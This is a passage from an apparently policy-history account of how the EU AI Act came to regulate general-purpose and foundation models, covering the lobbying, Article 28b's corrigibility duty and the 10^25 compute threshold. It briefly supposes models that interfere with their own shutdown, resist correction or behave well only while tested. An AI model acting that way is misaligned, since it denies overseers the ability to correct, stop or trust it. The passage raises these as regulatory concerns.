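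Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed a full set of articles. They resemble the French text in their numbering and much of their wording but are stricter. The institute defined general-purpose AI by what a system is "able" to do. To show why one purpose was not enough, it gave the example of an image recognition system that could identify both skin cancer and potholes. Developers would have to assess foreseeable misuse, look regularly for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. An outside body would check their compliance before release, whereas the French text would have let developers do this themselves.

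Its main argument was about fairness. A few large companies, mostly American, build general models, and hundreds of smaller European firms adapt them. If the law applied only to the adapted products, those firms would be in the same position as the hiring tool's supplier. The institute took much of this argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that compliance might be technically impossible for such firms and that they could be held fully responsible for damage the model caused. Virginia Dignum, one of ALLAI's founders, had reportedly threatened to leave the Commission's expert group over its passage on AGI. People who disagreed about superhuman AI could therefore agree that the law should cover general models.

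The institute also argued on safety grounds that a flaw in one general model can spread to every product built on it, so a bias might turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots at once. It added that such systems often surprise their developers, and that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs. The paper comes no closer than this to discussing loss of control. It does not mention AI that resists correction or exceeds human ability, although the institute had raised money for research on those problems.

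The choice of argument may have been tactical. Governments that wanted to protect small companies could support the institute's articles without accepting any forecast about AGI. But those governments might then settle for a solution that was fair to small companies and did nothing about control. For example, a contract that compensated the hiring tool's supplier for the model's errors would remove most of the unfairness without making the model easier to stop.

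The institute had at least one ally in Parliament. According to its paper, Axel Voss had suggested in his first draft opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee that the Act cover general-purpose systems by default. The previous autumn, Voss had written that AI could only perform narrow tasks.

### What the companies asked for

*Time* reported in 2023 that Google and Microsoft had both lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on whoever chose to apply AI to a high-risk use, rather than on the companies that built the largest models. OpenAI took the same side in a seven-page white paper, which it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022 and *Time* later published. OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but accepted that customers could put it to high-risk uses. It was concerned that the wording under discussion might cover all its general-purpose systems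 by default.

OpenAI also asked for narrower high-risk categories. It argued that using AI to draft a job description or exam questions for a teacher to edit should not count as high-risk. Both examples are reasonable, since a person still makes the decision that matters.

BusinessEurope, the federation of national employers' organisations, argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", might cut Europe off from useful systems and could have unknown effects on open-source software. It asked for an impact assessment, which the Council also promised in its cover note.

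The companies were right that customers have information developers lack. OpenAI could not know every use its customers would make of GPT-3, and a customer that screens job applicants is better placed to check the results for unfairness. But customers have no say in how a developer trains its model, which matters more for loss of control. OpenAI's 2018 charter had committed the company to making AGI safe, but the parts of the white paper that *Time* reported concern the classification of existing products.

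It is difficult to tell how much the lobbying achieved. OpenAI's September 2022 paper probably came too late to cause the postponement of the duties, though earlier lobbying may have helped. The Czech text that postponed them is dated 23 September, but the presidency based it on comments due from governments by 2 September. The general approach also exempts some systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, much as OpenAI wanted, but the Czech presidency had already consulted governments on the high-risk classification in July. The companies got a delay and kept the option of excluding high-risk uses, but they did not get general-purpose AI removed from the law.

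### Control in the general approach

The general approach does not state that AI may surpass humans or that people may lose control of it, so it does not assess how bad that would be. It would still have required developers of many general-purpose systems to meet some version of the requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, once the Commission had adopted its implementing act. These duties would have applied because a system could be put to a high-risk use, such as hiring, not because the model itself might escape control.

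One passage, in recital 48, does deal with control of the system itself. It says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a high-risk system has built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. The Council kept this sentence from the Commission's proposal. It is remarkable in a product safety law, because ordinary products such as lifts are not expected to override their own brakes. But it is in a recital, and Article 14 has no equivalent. The article requires a stop button or something similar but does not say that the system must be unable to interfere with it.

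The Council also made some less noticeable changes to the Commission's proposal that affect control:

- **Objectives.** The Council's Article 3(1) drops the phrase "human-defined" from the definition of AI, so the law would more easily cover a system that has developed its own goals. Recital 6 still assumes that humans supply the "final objectives".
- **Understanding.** Supervisors no longer have to be able to "fully" understand a system's capacities and limits. This is more honest about large models, but it also asks less of their developers.
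- **Risks.** Under Article 9, developers need to identify only the known and foreseeable risks "most likely to occur". The Commission's version had no such limit.

The change to Article 9 is probably the most important of these. It would have let developers' risk assessments omit the unlikely but very harmful dangers that the expert group had raised in 2018, and loss of control would have been among the first dangers they left out.

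The Council also widened the exemption for research. Slovenia's text had exempted research only if it did not lead to a product. Article 2(7) of the general approach excludes "any research and development activity regarding AI systems", and recital 12b extends this to companies' research on their own products. A company could therefore have trained and experimented with a superhuman model without being subject to the Act until it released the model or put it into service.

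## Parliament's position on foundation models, 2023

When the Council adopted its general approach in December 2022, Parliament was still working on its own position. Members of the lead committees had tabled more than 3,300 amendments, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). The deadline for amendments was 1 June 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so none could respond to it. Members had already considered general-purpose AI, however. Parltrack lists Amendment 717, for example, which proposes a recital on suppliers of general-purpose AI and numbers it 70a, as Slovenia had in the Council. In the spring of 2023, while prominent researchers were publicly warning about loss of control and human extinction, Parliament developed the rules it eventually adopted for models like the one behind ChatGPT.

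### The letters of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Jerusalem Post reported that Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other technology figures supported it. The signatories asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization". The institute had kept such arguments out of its 2022 proposals for the AI Act, which were mostly about fairness to small companies.

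Twelve members of Parliament who were working on the Act responded on 17 April with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without specifying which. They did not endorse a pause, but they accepted that the Act, which was meant to cover specific high-risk uses, needed additional rules for powerful general-purpose systems. They wrote that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it".

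The members promised rules for foundation models such as GPT-4. They also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit. They said AI laboratories should "maintain control over the evolution" of the systems they were building. The signatories belonged to five political groups, from the Greens to the European Conservatives and Reformists. One was Axel Voss, who had proposed removing mention of the threat to human control from Parliament's resolutions in 2016 and 2022.

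The pause letter probably did not cause the new rules. The negotiators' *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), dated three days before the members' letter, already contains an article on foundation models, Article 28b. It marks changes from a previous version, so drafting had begun even earlier. Article 28 cites the numbered amendments it draws on, but Article 28b cites none, which suggests that the negotiators wrote it themselves after the deadline for amendments. The members wrote in their letter that public access to powerful AI and its rapid improvement over the previous year had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". The success of ChatGPT is therefore the better-documented cause, though the pause letter may have made the work seem more urgent.

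The best-known warning of 2023 came on 30 May, after Parliament's lead committees had approved their text on 11 May. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 14 June the full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, and sent it back to the committees for negotiation with the Council.

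### What counted as a foundation model

Article 3(1c) of the European Parliament's adopted amendments, published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), defined a foundation model as one that "is trained on broad data at scale", is designed for general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A separate definition covered general-purpose AI systems, the products that companies may build on such models. This was clearer than the Council's definition, which put both in a single category that depended on the provider's intent.

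Parliament's definition of a foundation model does not include ability, so a small university model trained on a broad collection of text could qualify and would then have the same duties as the most capable model in the world. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* criticises the definition for concentrating on data, and argues that Parliament might be neglecting the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) and the computing power used to train it. Neither measures ability perfectly, but both would have helped to separate the largest models from the rest.

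Article 3(1e) of Parliament's text defines "large training runs" as the production of powerful AI models with computing resources "above a very high threshold". The April draft tasks a new EU body, the AI Office, with setting the threshold, recording known runs and publishing an annual report. This could have alerted regulators to a very capable model before its release. But the definition contains no number, and none of the duties in Article 28b depends on whether a model needed a large training run.

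Parliament did not use the term artificial general intelligence in these definitions, and lawyers warned against confusing the two. MediaLaws' *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation* argues that general-purpose systems perform many tasks but cannot generalise beyond their training data. That claim was disputable in 2023 and is much harder to defend now. It made little legal difference, though, because a foundation model that came to outperform people at most intellectual tasks would still have met all three conditions. Parliament's rules would therefore have applied to superhuman AI without anyone having to agree that it was possible.

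### The duties in Article 28b

Article 28b was the main departure from the Commission's proposal because its duties do not depend on how anyone uses the model. They cover free and open-source models as well as commercial ones. Before release, a developer would have to:

- show that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and document any risks it could not remove;
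- check whether its data sources were suitable and whether they were biased;
- achieve appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout the model's life;
- limit energy use and waste, once standards for doing so existed;
- write instructions and technical documentation for companies that build on the model;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

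Developers of models that generate text, images, audio or video would also have had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. The general duties would have helped the supplier of the supermarket's hiring software considerably, because it would have received the documentation it needed and the model's developer would already have looked for bias in the training data.

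The list of risks does not mention loss of control, but a system that people could no longer stop could threaten their health and safety. The legal question would have been whether this danger was "reasonably foreseeable", which was hard to deny because the heads of three leading AI companies had just signed a statement about extinction. Parliament also defined risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which left room for unlikely but catastrophic events. The Commission's expert group had used the same reasoning in 2018. The Council, by contrast, had limited risk assessments for high-risk systems to the risks "most likely to occur".

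A developer could still release a model with serious remaining risks if it documented them. The only real limit was that the model had to have an "appropriate" level of safety, which Parliament did not specify. Developers would also assess their own models because, according to Recital 60h, expertise was lacking and methods for outside audits were "still under development".

Parliament's April draft required independent experts to help reduce risks and evaluate the model. In June, Parliament made their involvement only one example of an "appropriate" method, so a developer could choose another. It also removed from Article 28b the "know your business customer" checks, which were modelled on the rules that make banks verify their clients' identities. Developers would have had to collect the name, address and identity document of each company using their model, take random samples of actual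 uses and report serious incidents to national authorities. These checks would have helped mainly against misuse, but the incident reports might also have revealed models that behaved in ways their developers had not expected.

The greatest weakness of Parliament's text was the timing of its duties. Under Article 28b, developers must reduce risks throughout development, but they have to comply only by the time they put a model on the market or into service. Article 2(5d) exempts earlier research, testing and development, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company's own first use of a system can count as putting it into service, but only if it happens "on the Union market". An American company that used a superhuman model internally would probably have had no duties under the text until it offered the model in Europe.

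### Corrigibility and human control

"Corrigibility", an unusual word in a law, comes from research on AI safety, where a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nick Bostrom had argued that capable systems have a reason to avoid interruption, and if so, they would not be corrigible automatically. Earlier EU drafts had required stop buttons, and in a recital to its proposal the Commission had asked for constraints that a system could not override. Article 28b would have gone further by making a developer responsible for how the model itself responded to correction.

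The April draft already contains the word "corrigibility", but the negotiators left no public explanation of who suggested it or what they meant by it, and the adopted text does not define it. A safety researcher might test for corrigibility by telling a model halfway through a task that engineers were about to replace it, giving it access to the program that would shut it down, and watching whether it interfered. A company's lawyer could argue that a model is corrigible in the ordinary sense if an update can fix its mistakes, a standard that nearly every commercial model would meet.

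Article 28b would not have settled how corrigible a model had to be, because it required only an "appropriate" level, with developers taking account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In 2023 there was no agreed way to measure corrigibility in the stronger sense. If the whole industry did poorly, a poor result might have been enough to comply. Even so, standards bodies would have had to work out a definition and a test, which would have been useful whatever the first version contained.

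Several other passages in the European Parliament's text concern control:

- **Delegation.** Recital 6a states that the law addresses new risks that may arise "by delegating control to AI systems", especially those that can evolve after deployment. It adds that people may find it hard to understand and monitor them. This comes close to a description of passive loss of control.
- **Objectives.** Article 3(1) refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" where the Commission had written "human-defined objectives". Recital 6 adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.
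- **Assessment.** Recital 60h asks developers, when they assess their models, to concentrate on gaining "sufficient technical understanding and control over the model".

The third passage may be a result of the April letter. The draft of 14 April has a version of this recital that mentions risk management and testing but not control over the model. In the letter, published three days later, the negotiators asked laboratories to keep control of what they were building, and by June the recital included a similar request. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the recital, but no document shows that it did.

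Under Article 4a, companies would have to make their "best efforts" to develop and use AI according to six principles, which Parliament adapted from the expert group's seven requirements. The first principle is that AI must function in a way that humans can "appropriately" control and oversee. The last includes monitoring AI's "long-term impacts on the individual, society and democracy", which loosely resembles the regular assessments that the group had recommended in 2019.

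Paragraph 2 greatly reduces the effect of this principle, although it looks like the binding version of Parliament's 2017 demand for human control "at all times" because it is in an article and covers all AI systems. Developers of foundation models would have complied with the principles by meeting the requirements of Articles 28 to 28b, which contain no general duty of human oversight. In practice, the principle of control would have required little more of them than an appropriate level of corrigibility.

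Parliament's stated reasons for Article 28b concerned commerce more than AI that resists its developers. The phrase "lack of control" in Recital 60g refers to companies that build on a model but have no say in how another company develops it. Gstrein and colleagues report a similar explanation from Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office. He said Parliament wanted a "holistic value chain" approach in which developers dealt with problems such as bias in language early, before they reached every product built on a model. A rule written for that purpose can still help with loss of control, but regulators would have had little reason to enforce it with that danger in mind.

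### Von der Leyen's speech and the four questions

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the head of the EU's executive, read the extinction statement aloud to Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, the most important speech of the EU's political year. The statement was more direct than the warning about the survival of the human species that members had removed from a non-binding resolution in 2017. Von der Leyen added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, and that there was "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly.

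The proposals that followed were much less dramatic. Von der Leyen asked Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, called it a "pro-innovation" law and sought voluntary commitments from companies before it applied. A new international panel would advise governments on AI's risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. European start-ups would get access to the EU's supercomputers to train their models. Von der Leyen did not ask the panel to examine the risk of extinction, though it could have done so. Cheaper computing power for developers would, if anything, speed up AI development.

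The members' letter, Parliament's position and the speech give quite different answers to the four questions:

| Question | Members' letter, April | Parliament's position, June | Von der Leyen's speech, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| May AI surpass humans? | Not stated; AI is "very powerful" | Not stated in the rules on foundation models | Not stated |
| May people lose control? | Implied: AI may outpace "our ability to steer it" | Partly: risks from "delegating control" | Implied: time to guide AI is running out |
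| How bad would that be? | "More challenging future scenarios" | Harm to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Extinction, in a quotation |
| Must anyone act? | No; laboratories are asked to keep control | Yes, if the Council agrees: developers must assess risks and make models corrigible | No; appeals to lawmakers, companies and other countries |

The only text that would have required anyone to act described the danger in the ordinary terms of EU law, and the gravest language appeared in texts that imposed no duties. Some of this difference is justified, because a rule against causing extinction would add little to a duty to reduce serious risks to health and safety.

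Article 28b left companies to decide for themselves whether losing control of a model was a foreseeable risk. Parliament could have named it as one without predicting when or whether it would happen. Developers would then have known that they had to test for it, and regulators could have asked for the results.

### Present harms and future ones

Many supporters of strict AI regulation disliked the warnings of 2023. Soon after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for an earlier paper on the dangers of large language models published a reply. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for existing harms, such as exploiting workers and spreading biased or false material. They also wanted regulation, but focused on transparency and accountability.

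Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, told the BBC on the day of Parliament's vote that extinction from AI was possible but unlikely, and that discrimination was a more pressing concern. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, said that while technology companies were "sounding the alarm over their own creations", Europe had proposed a concrete response. He did not deny the danger, but his remark reflected a common suspicion that companies were using distant risks to distract from rules they would soon have to follow.

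Human rights organisations concentrated on governments' existing uses of AI. Two days after the members' letter, Amnesty International (2023) and its partners published a statement calling on Parliament to protect human rights in the Act. In October they wrote to Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the other rapporteur, asking them to resist pressure to weaken Parliament's position. The letter, *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (Amnesty International, 2023), names law enforcement, migration and national security as the areas that the Act must regulate.

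These organisations had a practical reason to worry about competition from other causes. Negotiators have limited time and can insist on only so many points. If ministers and journalists spent the year discussing superhuman machines, Parliament might find it easier to give way on police use of facial recognition, which can already lead to wrongful arrests. People harmed by such systems also tend to have less influence in Brussels than the heads of AI companies.

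Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, which he described as "yes/and" rather than "either/or". He thought it would be reckless to ignore either present or future harms. The extinction statement called for giving AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, without asking governments to put it ahead of discrimination.

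Parliament's text supports this reply. Members banned real-time facial recognition in public places, removing the police exceptions the Commission had proposed. They also banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, and software that predicts from a person's characteristics whether they will commit a crime. Organisations would have to assess the effects on people's rights before using high-risk systems. Members approved these rules in the same vote as the duties on foundation models, so there is no sign that, by June, attention to powerful AI had led Parliament to weaken its protections against present harms.

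The two causes also share some remedies. Independent evaluators who examine a model before its release can look for both racist output and resistance to being shut down. A company that must document its data and keep testing its model will find more faults of every kind. But checking a hiring tool's rankings for bias would not reveal a model that behaved well only during testing, which takes different experts and experiments to detect. Parliament's list of duties was broad enough for both kinds of test, though a developer short of time or money could have concentrated on the risks Parliament had named.

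## The negotiations of late 2023

Parliament entered the final negotiations seeking binding duties for every foundation model, while the Council wanted the Commission to set the rules for general-purpose AI later. In December 2023 they agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the few that posed a "systemic risk", which in practice meant those trained with the most computing power.

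The negotiators met in private. The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2023) called the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who often worked from leaked drafts, a window into the process. Some drafts have since become public, along with position papers from governments and companies. These documents are better evidence of what each party wanted than briefings from unnamed officials.

### A top tier for "very capable" models

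The Commission seems to have introduced the idea of tiers into the negotiations. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, it reportedly suggested good practices, such as documentation and testing, for all foundation models and further duties, such as outside audits, for some of them. This account is third-hand, since Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) took it from a newsletter that quoted the news service Contexte, but it fits the documents that followed.

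Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a written version on 17 October. The top tier would cover "very capable foundation models", as quoted in *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. This meant models whose abilities exceeded anything then available and that people might "not yet" fully understand. Their developers would need regular checks by independent auditors and a strong plan for reducing risks. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten companies would qualify.

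Earlier drafts had defined general-purpose AI by its range of tasks, its provider's intentions or its training data. Spain's draft was apparently the first to base duties on a model's capabilities. Its reference to models that nobody fully understands also brought the text closer to the problem of control, though it did not say how to recognise such a model.

Gulf News compared the tiers to the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which reserves its strictest rules for the largest ones. Regulators can count a platform's users but have no equally simple measure of a model's ability. According to Techzine's *AI Act takes shape*, negotiators planned to use computing power but had not yet chosen a figure.

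The tiers soon met opposition. Mangin reports in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that several governments, including France and Germany, wanted the law to focus on the risks of AI systems rather than on the underlying models. On 10 November Parliament's negotiators left a meeting early, reportedly because two governments wanted the approach to foundation models withdrawn. Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's adviser, confirmed the walkout on the record in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Zenner put the chance of the law passing at 10% at most when Parliament's team left the room, and at 50% five days later.

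### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany set out their position in a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself". They therefore wanted the law to regulate general-purpose systems that people can put to specific uses, and to leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

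Their scheme would have worked as follows:

1. Each developer publishes a model card, a short document that describes what the model can do, its limits, and the results of tests for bias and security.
2. A new AI governance body helps write guidelines and may check the cards.
3. Companies report suspected breaches of the code to that body, which makes them public.
4. Nobody faces a penalty at first. If developers repeatedly break the transparency rules and fail to correct the problem, lawmakers could create penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.

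The only mandatory part of "mandatory self-regulation" was the model card, which developers were already publishing. The paper uses current industry practice as its example of what a card should contain. A company could have complied by reporting that its model sometimes resisted correction, and then released the model anyway.

The governments also wrote that they opposed "a two-tier approach for foundation models". Concern for small European companies alone does not easily explain this, because a top tier would have applied mostly to large American ones. The governments may have expected their own companies to reach that tier eventually, or they may have objected to any rule aimed at models. The paper's only reference to a danger from the models themselves concerns their security "against abuse", meaning misuse by people.

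Reports disagreed about the paper's likely effect. The Reuters story in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) predicted that it would speed up the negotiations, while Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* said that a compromise based on tiers now looked less likely. Three days earlier, Brando Benifei had told reporters that lawmakers could break the deadlock by leaving foundation models to later implementing acts, as the Council had once proposed, but he said this was "not the desired scenario".

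### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the American companies

France hoped that Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Mistral had raised €105 million within four weeks of its launch and had about 18 employees. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and former French minister for digital affairs, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, told a meeting with French and Italian officials that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home.

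These public statements show that both governments wanted to protect domestic companies. The evidence for how they came to act together is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory relies on an unnamed source for its claim that Germany increasingly supported the French position, and no public document shows that either company helped write the three-country paper.

The companies had a reasonable case against Parliament's version, which gave a start-up the same duties as Google. A fixed set of tests and documents costs a company of 18 people far more, relative to its size, than a company of 180,000. But that supports exempting smaller models, which tiers would have done.

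The large American companies did not all want the same thing. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules on only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the paper proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge, because the press reported Spain's tiers four days later. That inference is doubtful, because Open Future had published an account of the Commission's two-tier idea on 3 October. Microsoft had also asked governments to exempt foundation models that companies do not place on the market. This would exempt a powerful model that its developer uses only internally.

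Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) objected to many overlapping tiers and asked negotiators to reject the category of "general purpose systems at scale". Corporate Europe Observatory wrongly describes this as a request to reject the tier for advanced models. For the most advanced models, Google preferred a code of practice, and it added that any extra tier should depend on how models perform in tests.

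Industry had better access than its critics. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. This imbalance makes it easier for officials to hear about compliance costs than about dangers, though meetings do not prove influence.

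### Replies from scientists and civil society

On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be a "historic failure". Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre that popularised the term "foundation model", made a similar argument on 1 December, based largely on how little developers disclosed. It listed supporters of model rules across the political spectrum, from the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, to the Future of Life Institute. It also cited Luciano Floridi, who had reportedly threatened to leave the Commission's expert group in 2019 over its passage on long-term risks.

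Marietje Schaake had moved in the same direction. In 2016 she had proposed deleting Mady Delvaux's recital on superhuman AI, but in a video for GZERO Media's *Is the EU's landmark AI bill doomed*, she called the exclusion of foundation models a mistake, for reasons of safety, competition and democratic control.

In *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead*, the Mozilla Foundation proposed a "third way" that combined tiers and proportionate duties with exceptions in well-justified cases. It also asked lawmakers to take account of the special nature of open-source models.

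A few groups outside the talks raised loss of control or catastrophe. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), written for an organisation that studies global catastrophic risks, gave negotiators draft paragraphs on the most capable models, known as frontier models. *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the think tank CFG, warned that foundation models might soon pose a serious risk of misuse and "perhaps even loss of control". Most of the other replies appealed to transparency and to fairness for companies further down the supply chain, which the three governments could accept more easily.

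### What each side gained

On 19 November, the day after the three governments circulated their paper, the Commission offered a compromise that combined tiers with codes of practice for models posing systemic risks. Parliament's negotiators were also prepared to compromise and would accept a code as long as basic duties remained in the law, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

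A leaked draft from 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), already contains most of the eventual bargain.

| | Spain's tiers, October | Three-country paper, November | Leaked draft, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with extra duties | "Very capable" models | None | Models with "systemic risk" |
| Main duties for them | Reduce risks | Publish a model card, like all other developers | Evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
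| Outside checks | Regular, by independent auditors | A governance body could check model cards | Supervision by the Commission, with no compulsory outside auditor |
| Role of codes | Not central | In place of binding duties | A way to show compliance with binding duties |

France, Germany and Italy got their codes, but a developer that did not follow one would have to satisfy the Commission another way. Parliament secured binding duties but lost its requirement that models be corrigible (open to correction). For the supplier of the supermarket's hiring software, the main gain was that every general-purpose model, except some open-source ones, would come with information about its abilities and limits.

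The final trilogue began on 6 December and ended on the night of 8 to 9 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour marathon. Zenner and Dragoş Tudorache had told the IAPP that negotiators would have to settle the dispute over foundation models together with those over police use of biometric identification and the powers of national and EU authorities. Parliament kept binding rules for models but accepted exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition, the concession human rights groups had feared. No public record shows that Parliament accepted the exceptions in exchange for the rules.

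### Why they chose "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" came most directly from the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks such as harm to elections. Banking regulators had long used it for failures that spread through the financial system. It suited the negotiators because it could cover discrimination, disinformation, sabotage of power grids and loss of control, so they did not have to agree on which of these mattered most. It also sounded exceptional enough to apply to only a few companies.

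The leaked draft defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market and foreseeable harm to public health, safety, rights or society. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, calls these definitions "tautologically structured". They treat a model as posing a systemic risk because it is among the most capable, while defining systemic risk as risk that comes from being among the most capable.

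Kutterer also points out that OpenAI had already found most of GPT-4's known risks, including bias and false information, in smaller models. If those risks are not specific to advanced models, a strict reading of the definition might exclude them. Loss of control fits the definition better than bias does, since a model probably needs considerable ability to evade the people in charge of it. But because the definition compares models with one another, a model that was dangerous in 2024 could fall behind the most advanced ones by 2027, and so outside the definition, without becoming any safer.

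These definitions were so loose that companies needed a clearer test. The draft presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

### The arithmetic of 10²⁵

A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, with numbers that can have decimal places. The threshold applies to the total number of these operations performed during training. Some commentators, including Kutterer, confuse this total with operations per second, which measure a computer's speed.

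Engineers commonly estimate the total for a language model with a short formula:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Tokens are the pieces of text a model is trained on, often parts of words. For each token, training uses about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations.

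| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | About 32 times below |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times above |
| Hypothetical smaller model | 70 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | About a third below |

The hypothetical model is trained on the same amount of text as Llama 3.1 405B but falls below the threshold because it has fewer parameters. It would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer of a model above the threshold could argue that the model exceptionally posed no such risk.

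Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. GPT-3's training compute was more than 300 times the lowest threshold, and even Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below the highest. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, write that 10²⁵ was reportedly a middle ground between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, the figures that Parliament and the Commission wanted. They do not say explicitly which institution wanted which figure, but the lower, stricter one fits Parliament's position.

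Their source is a 2024 podcast, probably the interview announced in IAPP's *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations* with Laura Caroli, Benifei's lead technical negotiator. If so, this is a second-hand report of a participant's account. It suggests that the number was a political compromise and that nobody had found a danger that begins at 10²⁵.

### What the number measures and what it misses

Google made the fullest case against a threshold based on computing power in its October paper. It argued that more computing predicts greater ability only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same, and these change constantly. A small model can also gain some of a larger one's abilities with little computing by learning from its outputs. And a threshold would treat two developers who used equal amounts of computing the same, even if only one had tested its model thoroughly. Google proposed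 performance tests instead, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

Independent researchers share much of this criticism. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training computation a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it measures even ability only indirectly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how developers could make models more capable while staying below the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines how abilities may increasingly come from work done after the main training run. The risk of losing control of a model also depends on its access to tools and freedom to act, and a developer can increase both without more training.

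These are strong objections to using the number to decide whether a model is safe, but weaker objections to using it to choose which models to examine. A tax office may audit everyone above a certain income without assuming that they are all cheating. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts computing power as a first filter and praises the EU for using it mainly in that way. Google's performance tests would be a better measure, but Google admits in its own paper that such tests "are not commonly established", and regulators would have had to test every model before choosing which ones to examine.

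The threshold also helps with control because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much computing power it will use. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that companies are expected under the Act to plan for this, since they must reserve computing power in advance. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. A performance test, by contrast, can reveal a dangerous ability only once the model has it.

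The compute threshold was politically attractive because it affected so few companies. The Commission said in December 2023 that it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral and Aleph Alpha avoided the heavier duties for the time being, which made the governments' objections much less urgent. The Commission could also change the threshold later without a new law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as the most concrete of several ways to classify a model under the Act.

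After the deal and the Commission's press briefing, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* complained that it was "completely unclear" who would have to follow the stricter rules. That overstates the problem, but the threshold does depend on developers to calculate and report their own totals.

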